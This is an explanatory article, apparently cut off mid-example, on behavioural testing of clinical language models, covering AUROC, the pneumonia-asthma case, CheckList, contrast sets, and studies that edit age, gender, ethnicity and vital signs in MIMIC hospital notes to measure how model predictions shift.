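# Behavioural testing of clinical language models: editing patient descriptions to see what a model has learned

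## What behavioural testing is and what a test score leaves out

Behavioural testing examines a computer system by changing its input and recording any change in its output. In medicine, the system is a clinical language model, which takes medical text and returns a prediction, a diagnosis or advice. The tester changes one item in a patient description, such as the age, a heart rate or the tone of a message, and compares the model's output before and after. Researchers call the change an edit or a perturbation, and the two versions of the description a counterfactual pair. This is a black-box test because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works as well on a commercial chatbot as on a model whose code anyone can download.

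Most evaluations of clinical models only measure how often the model is right on patients or questions that were not in its training data. This score is useful, but two models with the same score can behave very differently, and one may have learned a pattern that no doctor would accept.

### The texts and the tasks

Clinical notes are written by hospital staff about real patients during their care. Many studies take them from MIMIC-III, a research database from the intensive care unit of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It holds about two million notes on 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns who stayed there between 2001 and 2012 (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020, *Hurtful Words*). A discharge summary, written at the end of a stay, usually names the final diagnosis, so a fair test of prediction uses the admission note, the part of the record that staff already had when the patient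 came in. Triage notes from emergency departments are rougher. They are short and hasty, with many misspellings and abbreviations that vary between hospital systems (Chen, Conway and colleagues, 2026, *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*).

A vignette is a short patient case written for teaching or testing. Its author chose every detail, and it usually comes with an agreed answer. Neither is true of a clinical note, which records what a busy nurse or doctor thought worth writing down.

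Models given notes usually predict an outcome. They return a probability that the patient will die in hospital, or one probability for each of many diagnoses. Models given vignettes commonly do triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) or answer exam questions. One study tested triage by ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes, the researchers ran each one under 16 conditions to get 960 responses, and three physicians independently set the right level of urgency. The tool rated 52% of the true emergencies as less urgent than they were, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Models have scored higher on exam questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on MedQA-USMLE, a set of questions from the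 United States medical licensing exam. The best reached 94.7% accuracy, and the human pass mark is 60%.

### What a held-out score measures

Developers who want a fair measure of accuracy set some patients aside as a test set before training. They train the model on the remaining patients, the training set, and then score it on the test set.

For models that output a probability, a standard score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the definition doesn't need one. Form every possible pair of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not. AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the patient who had it, with a tie counting as half:

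AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Random guessing gets an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 did not, which makes 199,640 pairs of one woman with a malignant tumour and one without. The model's AUROC of 0.91 means that it gave the woman with the malignant tumour the higher estimate in about 91% of those pairs.

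The AUROC depends only on the order of a model's probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of them by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although a doctor following the model would then advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

One weakness of the held-out set is that it usually comes from the same hospital, years and staff as the training set, so it shares the training data's peculiarities. The classic example dates from the mid-1990s and involved tables of patient data, not text. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. Neural networks scored best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Then a rule-learning program, trained on one of the project's datasets, learned that a history of asthma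 lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that relied on this rule would recommend sending asthmatics home.

The test set could not have revealed the problem, because its patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care and done well. A model with the asthma rule therefore predicted their outcomes accurately, and deleting the rule would, if anything, have lowered the score. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained new models on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients and tested them on another 4,352. The best model had an AUROC of 0.857 and contained the same asthma pattern.

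Testing at a different hospital helps with some of this. Chen and colleagues examined a model that detects self-harm in triage notes. Its AUPRC (a related score with a maximum of 1) was 0.85 at the Royal Melbourne Hospital, where its training notes came from, and 0.78 at Latrobe Regional Health, which serves a rural area. The two hospitals wrote about self-harm differently. Mentions of police stood out at Latrobe, while mentions of social stressors stood out in Melbourne, where the emergency department has its own mental health team. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) reports a different method with almost no drop, scoring 0.887 in Melbourne and 0.884 at Latrobe without retraining. But testing at a second hospital would not have exposed the asthma rule if that hospital also sent its asthmatics to intensive care, as most hospitals presumably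 would.

Exam scores have a similar problem, because a model earns the same mark whether it reasons through the case, recognises the answer among the choices or remembers the question from its training data. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that fall must be because open questions are harder. Remembering the questions seems to matter less than one might fear. The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four from its answer choices alone, but accuracy held up on the rest.

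### A worked example

An invented example shows what an edit adds. Two models read the notes of four men, two of whom died in hospital, and both give the same four probabilities of death. The tester then changes only the word "man" to "woman" in each note.

| Patient | Outcome | Model A, "man" | Model A, "woman" | Model B, "man" | Model B, "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | died | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
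| 2 | died | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | survived | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | survived | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The patients form four pairs of one who died and one who survived. Both models give the patient who died the higher probability in all four pairs, so both have an AUROC of 1. After the edit, Model A's probabilities are unchanged and Model B's have halved. Model B still gives the patients who died higher probabilities (0.40 and 0.30) than the patients who survived (0.15 and 0.05), so its AUROC on the edited notes is also 1. Anyone who compared the models by AUROC, before or after the edit, would conclude that they were equally good.

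The probability shift, which is the change in the probability a model gives to an outcome after the edit, does distinguish the two models. It is zero for every patient under Model A, and ranges from −0.05 to −0.40 under Model B, with an average of −0.225. Another measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the model's final answer changes. If the hospital closely watches every patient with a predicted risk above 0.5, patients 1 and 2 drop off Model B's watch list once their notes say "woman", a flip rate of 50%. With a threshold of 0.2, only patient 3 would drop off, and the flip rate would be 25%. Only the flip rate depends on the threshold, which is a good reason to report both measures.

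When a chatbot returns only an answer, the tester can measure only the flip rate, the share of answers that change when the patient description is edited. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put a phrase giving the patient's race and sex in front of each of 150 exam vignettes. Across six models and six such phrases, 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) differed from the answer to the plain vignette. When a vignette did not open with the patient's age, their software inserted an age of 45, even when the patient was a newborn, so some of the flips may be responses to a garbled case. The flip rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many answers would change after a harmless rewording.

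A developer cannot tell from the edited notes whether Model B is wrong, because nobody knows whether patient 1 would have died had he been a woman. If women with the same illness really did die half as often, halving the probability would be correct. The developer could look into this by checking calibration (whether predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs) among real women in the test set.

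### CheckList and contrast sets

Behavioural testing came to language processing from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a procedure and free tool for testing language models. It borrowed the idea of black-box testing and two more specific techniques, the unit test and the metamorphic test. A unit test runs one small part of a program on simple cases with known answers. A metamorphic test checks the relation between two outputs, and can be used without knowing whether either is correct. For example, a flight search should never return more flights when the price limit is lowered.

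CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks one ability with a set of simple cases whose answers are known. In an invariance test, the edit should leave the output unchanged, and in a directional test, it should move the output in a known direction. Ribeiro and colleagues tried all three on commercial programs that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The table gives their results for Google's program, with an invented clinical counterpart for each type of test.

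| Test type | Example from CheckList | Failure rate | Clinical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% | "Denies chest pain" does not mean chest pain |
| Invariance | A different place name in a tweet leaves the sentiment unchanged | 20.8% | A different hospital name leaves the risk unchanged |
| Directional | Adding "You are lame" does not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% | Adding a dangerously low blood pressure does not lower the risk of death |

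For the invariance tests, they counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, so a small change that crossed a threshold did not count. Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled answers, because they compare one output with another. This is an advantage with hospital notes, because an edited note describes a patient who never existed and has no recorded outcome.

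The systems in that study are long out of date, but the results still show how much an average can leave out. Two research models were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on benchmark sentences that contained a negation. On simple sentences of the form "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", the same two models failed 74.0% and 30.2% of the time.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a user study in which eighteen people with experience in language processing had two hours to find faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Six of them worked unaided and averaged 5.8 tests and 2.2 serious bugs each. Another six had a list of abilities to consider, such as handling negation or the order of events, and averaged 10.2 tests and 5.5 serious bugs. The last six had the list plus templates for producing test sentences in bulk, and averaged 13.5 tests and 6.2 serious bugs. The groups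 were small, and participants rated the severity of the bugs themselves, though a fresh rater arrived at nearly identical totals. Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list alone, which suggests that the unaided group mainly lacked ideas about what to test. CheckList also helped experts at Microsoft, whose product had already gone through many cycles of testing and customer feedback. In about five hours, the team ran some 20 tests and found many bugs that were new to them.

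A model that gave the same answer to every text would pass every invariance test. To catch such a model, a tester has to make an edit that changes the correct answer, then check that the model's answer changes to match. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to examples from ten language datasets, typically edits that changed the right answer. They called each group of edited examples a contrast set. On DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model's score fell from 79.9 on the original examples to 54.2 on the edited ones. Its consistency, the share of sets in which it got the original and every edited version right, was 39.0%. In the four datasets where the researchers tested people, their scores were only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples, so added difficulty is unlikely to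 explain most of the model's fall.

### Editing one patient and comparing groups of patients

An edit test is easily confused with another common check, which compares a model's accuracy across groups of patients. Zhang and colleagues ran this second kind of check on a language model trained on the MIMIC-III notes, measuring its recall in each group across 57 prediction tasks. Recall is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, and the recall gap is one group's recall minus another's. The gap between men and women was statistically significant in 13 tasks, 8 of which favoured men. For Hispanic patients it was significant in 7 tasks, none of them in their favour. Patients on Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65, had the largest number of significant gaps, with 33, and 85% of those were in their favour.

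Gaps like these matter to patients whatever their cause, but they do not show that the model responds to the word "woman". Zhang and colleagues suggest that women may have more complex combinations of illnesses, which would make any single disease harder to predict. They consider it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to tell true medical differences apart from unwanted bias.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups whose patients differ. Suppose half the patients in group X have a 90% chance of a disease and the other half have a 10% chance, while in group Y half have a 60% chance and the other half have a 40% chance. Both groups have 50 cases per 100 patients. A model that gives every patient's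 exact risk and flags everyone above 50% catches 45 of the 50 cases in group X, a recall of 90%, but 30 of the 50 in group Y, a recall of 60%. This 30-point gap arises even though the model does not use group membership.

An edit test changes one characteristic in a patient's note and keeps the rest the same. Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) applied CheckList's approach to hospital notes in *What Do You See in this Patient?*. They built every test group from the same patient cases, so the groups differed only in the characteristic under study. With the invented model above, changing the group named in the note would not change the prediction, and the test would correctly show no response to that word. The matching depends on the edited note still describing a plausible patient, which it does not if it says "woman" but still lists a prostate operation.

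The edit test also misses some failures. If a hospital keeps less detailed notes on patients who speak little English, a model may do badly for them without responding to any mention of their language. Measuring recall separately for each patient group would reveal this problem, but editing the mention of language would not, so a developer who cares about both kinds of failure has to run both tests.

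### Untried edits and unexplained changes

An edit test covers only the edits that somebody thought to make. In the pneumonia project, a tester could have added asthma to a patient's record, and the neural network's predicted risk would very probably have fallen. But someone had to think of asthma first, and the researchers knew about the problem only because the rule-learning program produced rules that people could read. They worried about what else the network might have learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive extra care, and the network might have learned to predict a lower risk for them because of their pregnancy. So the researchers gave up the more accurate networks and used logistic regression, whose weights they could inspect and correct.

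A pass is therefore much weaker evidence than a failure. Gardner and colleagues grant that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning they can reveal that a model behaves incorrectly but cannot confirm that it behaves correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues were just as cautious when the commercial programs passed their fairness tests by rating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral every time. They concluded only that the programs were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

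Behavioural testing also doesn't show why a prediction changed. Suppose that adding "history of asthma" to a note lowers the predicted risk of death. The model may have learned the effect of intensive care, or it may link asthma with younger patients. The extra words may also have pushed a more alarming sentence past the limit of what the model can read. The tester would see the same drop in every case. In the pneumonia project, the explanation came from doctors, who judged that the rule was probably a true pattern and pointed to the care that asthmatics received, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The right repair depends on the cause. Caruana and colleagues list several options for the asthma problem, including retraining without asthmatic patients and removing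 asthma from the model's inputs. Neither would help much if the problem were the length of the note.

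## Changing age, gender and ethnicity in hospital admission notes

Edit tests of clinical language models largely begin with *What Do You See in this Patient?*, which van Aken and colleagues posted in 2021 and published in revised form at a workshop in July 2022. They rewrote thousands of hospital notes so that every patient appeared in turn as a woman, as a man, as an 18-year-old, as a 73-year-old, as White, as Asian and so on, and compared the predictions of three models. The models, now outdated, belong to the BERT family, which dates from 2018 and can read only a page or so of text. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on eight large language models, with an expected direction of effect for many of the edits. The older study is still worth examining in detail because its published numbers show how much a finding depends on which comparison the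 tester makes.

### The notes and the three models

The notes come from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care database. Its adult patients have a median age of 65.8 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). Privacy rules required hiding the exact age of anyone over 89, so the notes use the fixed label "Age over 90" instead.

Few admission notes are publicly available, so van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, made their own from discharge summaries. They kept only the sections covering what staff would have known on arrival, such as the main complaint, medical history, current medicines and physical exam. They also filtered for phrases that revealed the outcome, such as "patient deceased". This left 48,745 notes of about 400 words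 each, and in 5,136 of them (10.5%) the patient died in hospital. Some hints may remain, since whoever wrote a discharge summary already knew how the stay had ended.

The edit study used the 9,829 notes in the test set. Each model returned a probability of death and a probability for each of 1,266 diagnosis codes. All three models share one architecture, and all three learned the prediction tasks from the same training notes with the same settings. They differ in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text before anyone gives it a specific task:

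- BioBERT started from the general-purpose BERT and continued on biomedical research articles.
- CORe started from BioBERT and then practised matching admission text to discharge text, judging whether the two passages came from the same patient.
- PubMedBERT learned from biomedical articles alone, with a vocabulary built for medicine.

On the diagnosis task, CORe and BioBERT may differ in more than their pre-training. CORe's diagnosis score is identical to one that van Aken and colleagues report in the CORe paper for a version also trained to predict more detailed codes and words from the code descriptions. BioBERT's score matches that of a version without this extra training. This complication does not apply to the mortality task.

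### Putting every patient in every group

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the phrases that the training notes use for each characteristic, such as the different ways of writing that a patient is female.
2. For each group, go through all 9,829 notes. If a note gives a different value, change it. If it gives none, add one. If the patient already belongs to the group, leave the note alone.
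3. Run each model on every version of every note.
4. Average the predictions within each group and compare the averages.

For gender, the software changed both the mention and the pronouns, and the groups were female, male and transgender. The ethnicity groups were White, African American, Hispanic and Asian, plus a version with no mention of ethnicity. Age had 73 groups, one for each year from 18 to 89 and one for "over 90", which produced 717,517 notes for each model to process.

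Van Aken and colleagues do not list deletion among their operations, although they presumably needed it to produce the "no mention" version of notes that stated an ethnicity. Staff record ethnicity only occasionally, so for most patients the ethnicity edit added a word, whereas the gender edit usually replaced one.

### Similar rankings, very different risks

By AUROC, the three models are hard to tell apart. Their average predictions are far apart.

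| Model | AUROC, mortality (%) | AUROC, diagnoses (%) | Mean predicted risk of death | Deaths implied among 9,829 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 84.28 | 83.75 | 0.333 | about 3,270 |
| CORe | 84.04 | 83.54 | 0.243 | about 2,390 |
| BioBERT | 82.55 | 82.81 | 0.120 | about 1,180 |

The mean risks are for the notes that don't mention ethnicity. If patients in the test set died at the same rate as in the whole collection, about 1,040 of them died. BioBERT, which has the lowest AUROC, comes closest to that number, while PubMedBERT, which has the highest, predicts about three times too many deaths. This can happen because AUROC doesn't measure how closely the predicted risks match the actual death rate.

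PubMedBERT's lead over CORe is also tiny, at 0.24 percentage points of mortality AUROC. With about 1,040 deaths in the test set, a standard approximation puts the sampling error of each model's AUROC at around 0.8 points. The difference between the models is estimated somewhat more precisely than that suggests, because both scored the same patients, but I would not rely much on their ranking.

### Gender, and a word with seven training examples

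To compare groups, van Aken and colleagues take a group's mean probability and subtract the mean of the other groups:

cᵢ = pᵢ − (sum of pⱼ over the other groups) ÷ N

Here pᵢ is the mean probability in group i, and N is the number of other groups. They apply the formula to diagnoses, but it works equally well for the risk of death. These are the results for CORe:

| Group | Mean predicted risk | Mean of the other two groups | Deviation |
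|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.239 | 0.237 | +0.002 |
| Male | 0.245 | 0.234 | +0.011 |
| Transgender | 0.229 | 0.242 | −0.013 |

The deviations always add up to zero, so a low value for one group raises the others. Women are slightly above average here even though CORe predicts a lower risk for them than for men. Without the transgender group, the deviation for women would be −0.006.

The other two models also predict a lower risk for transgender patients, by 0.008 (PubMedBERT) and 0.003 (BioBERT). PubMedBERT's predictions are higher overall than BioBERT's, so the two drops are similar as a share of the mean for the other two groups, at 2.4% for PubMedBERT and 2.5% for BioBERT. The drop for CORe is 5.4%.

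Van Aken and colleagues think the pattern probably arises because most transgender patients in the training notes were young, and they warn that it could harm older transgender patients. But the word "transgender" appears only seven times in the training notes. If seven patients each had the average 10.5% risk of dying, the chance that all of them would survive is 0.895⁷, or about 46%. The models could easily have learned a link between the word and survival by chance. They may also have learned some association during pre-training, and the test cannot separate these explanations. The agreement between all three models is weak evidence for any of the explanations, because the models trained on the same seven mentions.

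PubMedBERT's diagnosis predictions changed the most. Mentioning that a patient was transgender lowered its predicted probability for most of the 24 most common diagnoses, with exceptions including drug abuse and irregular heart rhythms. The clearest change in BioBERT's predictions was a lower probability of urinary tract disorders for men, which makes medical sense given the difference in anatomy.

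In the CORe paper, van Aken and colleagues had earlier switched the gender in 20 notes and found that CORe's predicted mortality was 5% higher for men on average. In the larger test of 9,829 notes, the corrected difference was 0.006, or about 2.5% of the risk for women. PubMedBERT's predicted mortality was 0.002 higher for women.

### Age as a number and as a label

Age is the only one of the three characteristics that almost everyone would expect to have a clear effect on mortality. CORe's predicted risk rises with age and roughly follows the death rates in the training data. PubMedBERT's rises a little after 60 and more steeply at the "over 90" label. BioBERT's hardly changes until that label, where it rises.

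BioBERT may be worse at using numbers than at using a distinctive phrase. The label also covers the oldest patients, so a jump there is not unreasonable in itself. BioBERT's predictions may still differ between old and young patients when the curve is flat, because the edit measures only the response to the stated age. A note about an 85-year-old often mentions dementia, a nursing home or a long list of medicines, and these other signs of age stay in place when the tester changes the age to 30.

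The three models resemble each other more in their predictions of diagnoses. Acute kidney failure becomes more likely with age and drug abuse less likely, as in the training data, but the models' curves are flatter. They should be flatter, because older patients in the training data differ from younger ones in many ways besides age, and the edit changes only the age. A model that reproduced the full difference between age groups would count the other illnesses twice.

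The curves are also jagged. For example, the models give a higher risk of irregular heart rhythms at 73 than at 74, which has no medical explanation. BERT-type models break text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and van Aken and colleagues suggest that the models do not represent 73 and 74 as consecutive numbers. Each age would then be a separate word with its own associations. In the preprint, they wrote that the influence of age is "solely" based on these tokens, but in the published version only that it might be.

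Chance variation in the training data would be enough to produce such jumps. Once the test set is removed, at most 38,916 notes remain for training, an average of about 530 for each of the 73 ages. With a death rate of 10.5%, the rate observed in a group of that size has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so neighbouring ages will often differ by about two points by chance. A model that treated age as a number would smooth out these differences, but CORe reproduced many of them.

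### Ethnicity and the choice of comparison

The mean predicted risk of death for each ethnicity looks like this:

| Model | No mention | White | African American | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 0.333 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.331 | 0.330 |
| CORe | 0.243 | 0.235 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.238 |
| BioBERT | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

Mentioning any ethnicity lowers the predicted risk in every model, as Van Aken and colleagues report. They add that White and African American patients receive the lowest probabilities, which is true of PubMedBERT, where the two are tied. In CORe, however, "White" has the lowest risk of the four mentions and "African American" the highest, and in BioBERT these two positions are swapped.

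In CORe, going from no mention to "White" lowers the risk by 0.008, while going from "White" to "African American" raises it by 0.004. Rounding makes the ratio uncertain, but the presence of a mention seems to matter about twice as much as the choice between these two. So a tester who asks how CORe responds to "African American" can get three answers:

- Compared with no mention, the risk falls by 0.004.
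- Compared with "White", it rises by 0.004.
- Compared with the mean of the other four versions, as in the formula, it rises by about 0.001.

All three are correct, but they measure different things. The first combines the effect of stating any ethnicity with the effect of stating this particular one. The second cancels out the effect the mentions share, so it is a better test of whether the model treats two groups differently. The first is closer to what happens on a ward, where some doctors record a patient's ethnicity and others don't. American doctors mention race more often for Black patients than for White ones, so even a model that responded identically to every stated ethnicity could affect the two groups unequally.

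It is unclear why any mention of ethnicity would lower the risk. Staff may have recorded ethnicity more often for patients who were well enough to give a full history. Alternatively, any extra word might have had the same effect, or the addition may have pushed the last words of a long note past these models' 512-token limit. Adding a neutral word in the same place would have helped to narrow down the cause.

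The diagnosis results look more worrying. In CORe, and less strongly in BioBERT, mentioning that a patient is African American lowered the predicted probability of many diagnoses. Van Aken and colleagues point out that doctors who relied on such a model might order fewer tests for these patients, which would reinforce existing inequalities in care. PubMedBERT's predictions changed more, with some probabilities rising and others falling. It predicted higher probabilities of hypertension and drug abuse for African American patients, of unspecified anaemia for Hispanic patients, and of chronic kidney disease when the note mentioned no ethnicity.

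Changing the stated ethnicity also leaves other signs of it in the note. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed words such as "Black" and "Caucasian" from MIMIC-III nursing notes and trained models to predict whether the patient was Black or White. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83, and a similar test at a New York hospital gave 0.78. The 42 physicians they surveyed could not make this prediction accurately. Some of the clues were illnesses that are more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell anaemia. Others had more to do with what staff recorded. Mentions of bruising and redness pointed to White patients, although nurses should note these signs in everyone. In one case, adding that a patient's mother was "loving and caring" changed the prediction from Black to White.

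A model could therefore treat Black patients worse on the basis of such clues, yet make the same prediction when a tester changes the word. Adam and colleagues found in a simulation that models trained on notes without racial terms still reproduced biased treatment decisions. A small shift in the ethnicity table shows only that the word has little average effect on the prediction. Patients of different ethnicities may still get unequal predictions.

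### What an average can hide

In the published version, van Aken and colleagues compare their method to the partial dependence plot, an older tool for studying models that use tables of data. To draw one for age, an analyst sets every patient's age to 18, leaves all their other data alone and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for 19, 20 and so on. In symbols, with n patients and a model f:

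average prediction at age a = (1/n) × sum over all patients of f(a, the rest of that patient's data)

This is the same calculation as the mean of a test group, with a note in place of a row of data, so it has the same weaknesses. Statisticians have studied these for years.

Opposite effects can cancel in an average. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, built an example with 1,000 artificial cases in which raising one variable by 1 lowers the outcome by 5 in about half the cases and raises it by 5 in the rest, depending on the sign of another variable. They trained a model on these data, and its partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction, was nearly flat, as if the variable had no effect. To fix this, they drew a separate curve for each case, which made the two opposing groups obvious.

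Shifts could cancel in the same way among hospital patients. Suppose that changing "man" to "woman" raises the predicted risk by 0.10 for heart patients and lowers it by 0.10 for an equal number of trauma patients. The mean shift is zero, even though the model responds strongly to gender for every patient. PubMedBERT's difference of 0.002 between women and men might mean that gender barely affects its predictions or that large effects mostly cancel, and the published averages are consistent with both. The study produced matched predictions for every patient, so a histogram of the individual shifts, or their mean absolute value, would have settled the question.

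Individual effects may be larger. In the paper's opening illustration, five versions of a one-sentence description get predicted risks of death from 31% to 84%. But so short a text gives a model little other information, and one of the edits raises the age from 58 to 86. Three of the versions also drop the word "acute", so some pairs differ in more than the characteristic being tested.

Apley (2016) points out in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that partial dependence plots also require predictions for combinations of values far from the training data, where a model's output can be unreliable. Half of the adults in MIMIC-III are over 65, so the point for age 18 on the mortality curve comes largely from notes that describe the illnesses of old people. A model's prediction for an 18-year-old with dementia and two hip replacements reveals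 little about its predictions for real 18-year-olds. Apley's alternative adds up the effects of small local changes, and a tester could do something similar with hospital notes by changing each patient's age by only a few years.

The study also reports no confidence intervals, significance tests or repeated training runs. Sampling error is probably a minor issue for the averages. If the individual shifts had a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean over 9,829 notes would have a standard error of about 0.0005, and a difference of 0.004 would be about eight times as large. The lack of repeated training matters more. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the notes, so two runs of the same procedure can produce models that respond differently to the same edit. With one trained model of each kind, the study shows that models with similar AUROCs can behave differently. It would need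 several runs of each kind to support its further conclusion that pre-training explains the difference.

### Judging a change without a right answer

Van Aken and colleagues chose not to check any of the edited predictions against the patients' recorded outcomes. Their reasons are that a record shows only one of the many courses a patient's illness and treatment could have taken, and that the recorded diagnoses may reflect biased care. They put this more strongly in the preprint, writing that clinical data have "no real ground truth".

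The evidence comes from van Aken and colleagues' CORe paper, in which doctors reviewed 20 of the model's cases. In 60% of the cases, the note contained signs of a diagnosis or procedure that was missing from the recorded codes. In 85%, the model made a prediction that was counted as an error but that the doctors considered medically reasonable. Twenty cases is a small sample, but when reasonable predictions are counted as errors in most of them, the recorded codes are a poor standard for judging the model. The objection is weaker for mortality, since a hospital knows whether a patient died. But that outcome still depends on the treatment, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

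Because the test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, it can be used for rare groups. The training notes contain only seven transgender mentions, so the test set would probably contain about two, far too few to measure accuracy. Editing the notes produces 9,829 that contain the word, enough to measure the model's average response to it precisely. But very few of the patients behind those notes are transgender, so this measurement doesn't show how well the model would serve transgender patients.

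Van Aken and colleagues accept as a limitation that no result counts as a pass or a failure. A higher predicted risk might help patients by leading doctors to run more tests, or harm them by leading doctors to treat the wrong illness or overlook another one. They see the same difficulty with rare words. A model ought to take a rare disease seriously even if it appears only seven times in the training data, though it also seems reasonable for a word that rare to have little influence.

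In practice they judge some of the results using medical knowledge. They call the lower risk of urinary tract disorders in men plausible and the lower diagnosis probabilities for African American patients potentially harmful. Both judgements seem sensible to me.

 

But they come from outside the test, which shows only that the predictions changed. PubMedBERT's higher probability of hypertension for African American patients is harder to judge, because hypertension really is more common among Black Americans. The shift could reflect a true difference in risk, or it could lead a doctor to settle on a familiar diagnosis too early. In the preprint, van Aken and colleagues warned against simply removing a model's response to patient characteristics, as developers do with general-purpose language models, because some of these characteristics are real risk factors.

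They propose leaving the decision to medical professionals and suggest informing it by adding behavioural results to model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model's intended use and performance. A doctor could learn from a card for CORe that its average predicted risk of death is more than twice the actual death rate, and that it predicts a lower risk for patients described as transgender, a word that appeared seven times in its training data. An AUROC of 84.04 shows neither fact. The card would also have to name the comparison behind each figure, since a doctor who read only that "African American" lowers CORe's predicted mortality would not know that "White" lowers it twice as much.

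## Changing vital signs, where medicine predicts the direction

Doctors agree that a resting heart rate of 120 beats per minute is usually a worse sign than one of 89, though they may disagree about how a patient's ethnicity should affect a predicted risk of death. A tester who edits the vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen level) therefore has an expected direction for each change, which van Aken and colleagues mostly lacked.

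Tests of this kind have already caught a serious fault in a model that reads tables of data instead of text. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return and that had passed every conventional check. The test made each patient worse on one feature at a time to see whether the predicted risk would fall, and it did.

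DeVisE (Demographics and Vital signs Evaluation) applies the idea to hospital notes. A 2025 preprint by Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues tested five models on predicting how long a patient would stay. Some were fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further on that task. The version they published in March 2026 tests eight models on predicting both length of stay and death. All eight are zero-shot, meaning they had no training on the task.

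### Notes, bins and edits

The 1,001 original notes come from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III from the same Boston hospital. As in the earlier study, the researchers kept only the sections with information available at admission. They also used a template to write a second version of each note, containing only the patient's demographics and vital signs. The original notes are closer to what a hospital would give a model, while the template versions show how a model responds to a vital sign when the note contains little else.

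For each vital sign, the researchers divided the possible values into bins based on clinical guidelines and gave each bin a severity. These are the bins for heart rate in the preprint, with the severity as a distance from normal:

| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Bin | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | very low | 3 |
| 41–50 | low | 1 |
| 51–90 | normal | 0 |
| 91–110 | high | 1 |
| 111–130 | very high | 2 |
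| 131–200 | life-threateningly high | 3 |

They then drew five values from each bin, with every value equally likely, and substituted each one for the real value in the note. Together with the demographic edits, this produced 166,731 edited notes, or about 167 for each original.

The vital signs in the notes often disagreed with those in the database's tables, so the researchers used a language model, Llama 3 70B, to extract the numbers to replace from the physical exam section. A manual review found errors in 5% of the extractions. The researchers then used a file-comparison program to list every difference between the original and edited notes, and corrected any edit that had changed the wrong thing.

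These checks confirm that the edit changed the right number, but not that the original number made sense. In the preprint, the patients' temperatures average 97.1°F with a standard deviation of 7.7°F, which is far too wide for living people. If about one reading in sixty were in Celsius, the figures would be almost exactly these. If that is the explanation, a few patients with a normal temperature of 37°C were recorded as 37°F at the start of the test. They are too few to affect the averages much.

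### Measuring one edit in several ways

One of the paper's examples changes a patient's heart rate from 89 to 120. The text calls 120 "high", but by the bins it is "very high", so the severity rises from 0 to 2 and the predicted risk of death should go up. Suppose that a model's risk of death for this patient goes from 0.10 to 0.15. (These predictions, and the other numbers in the examples below, are invented.)

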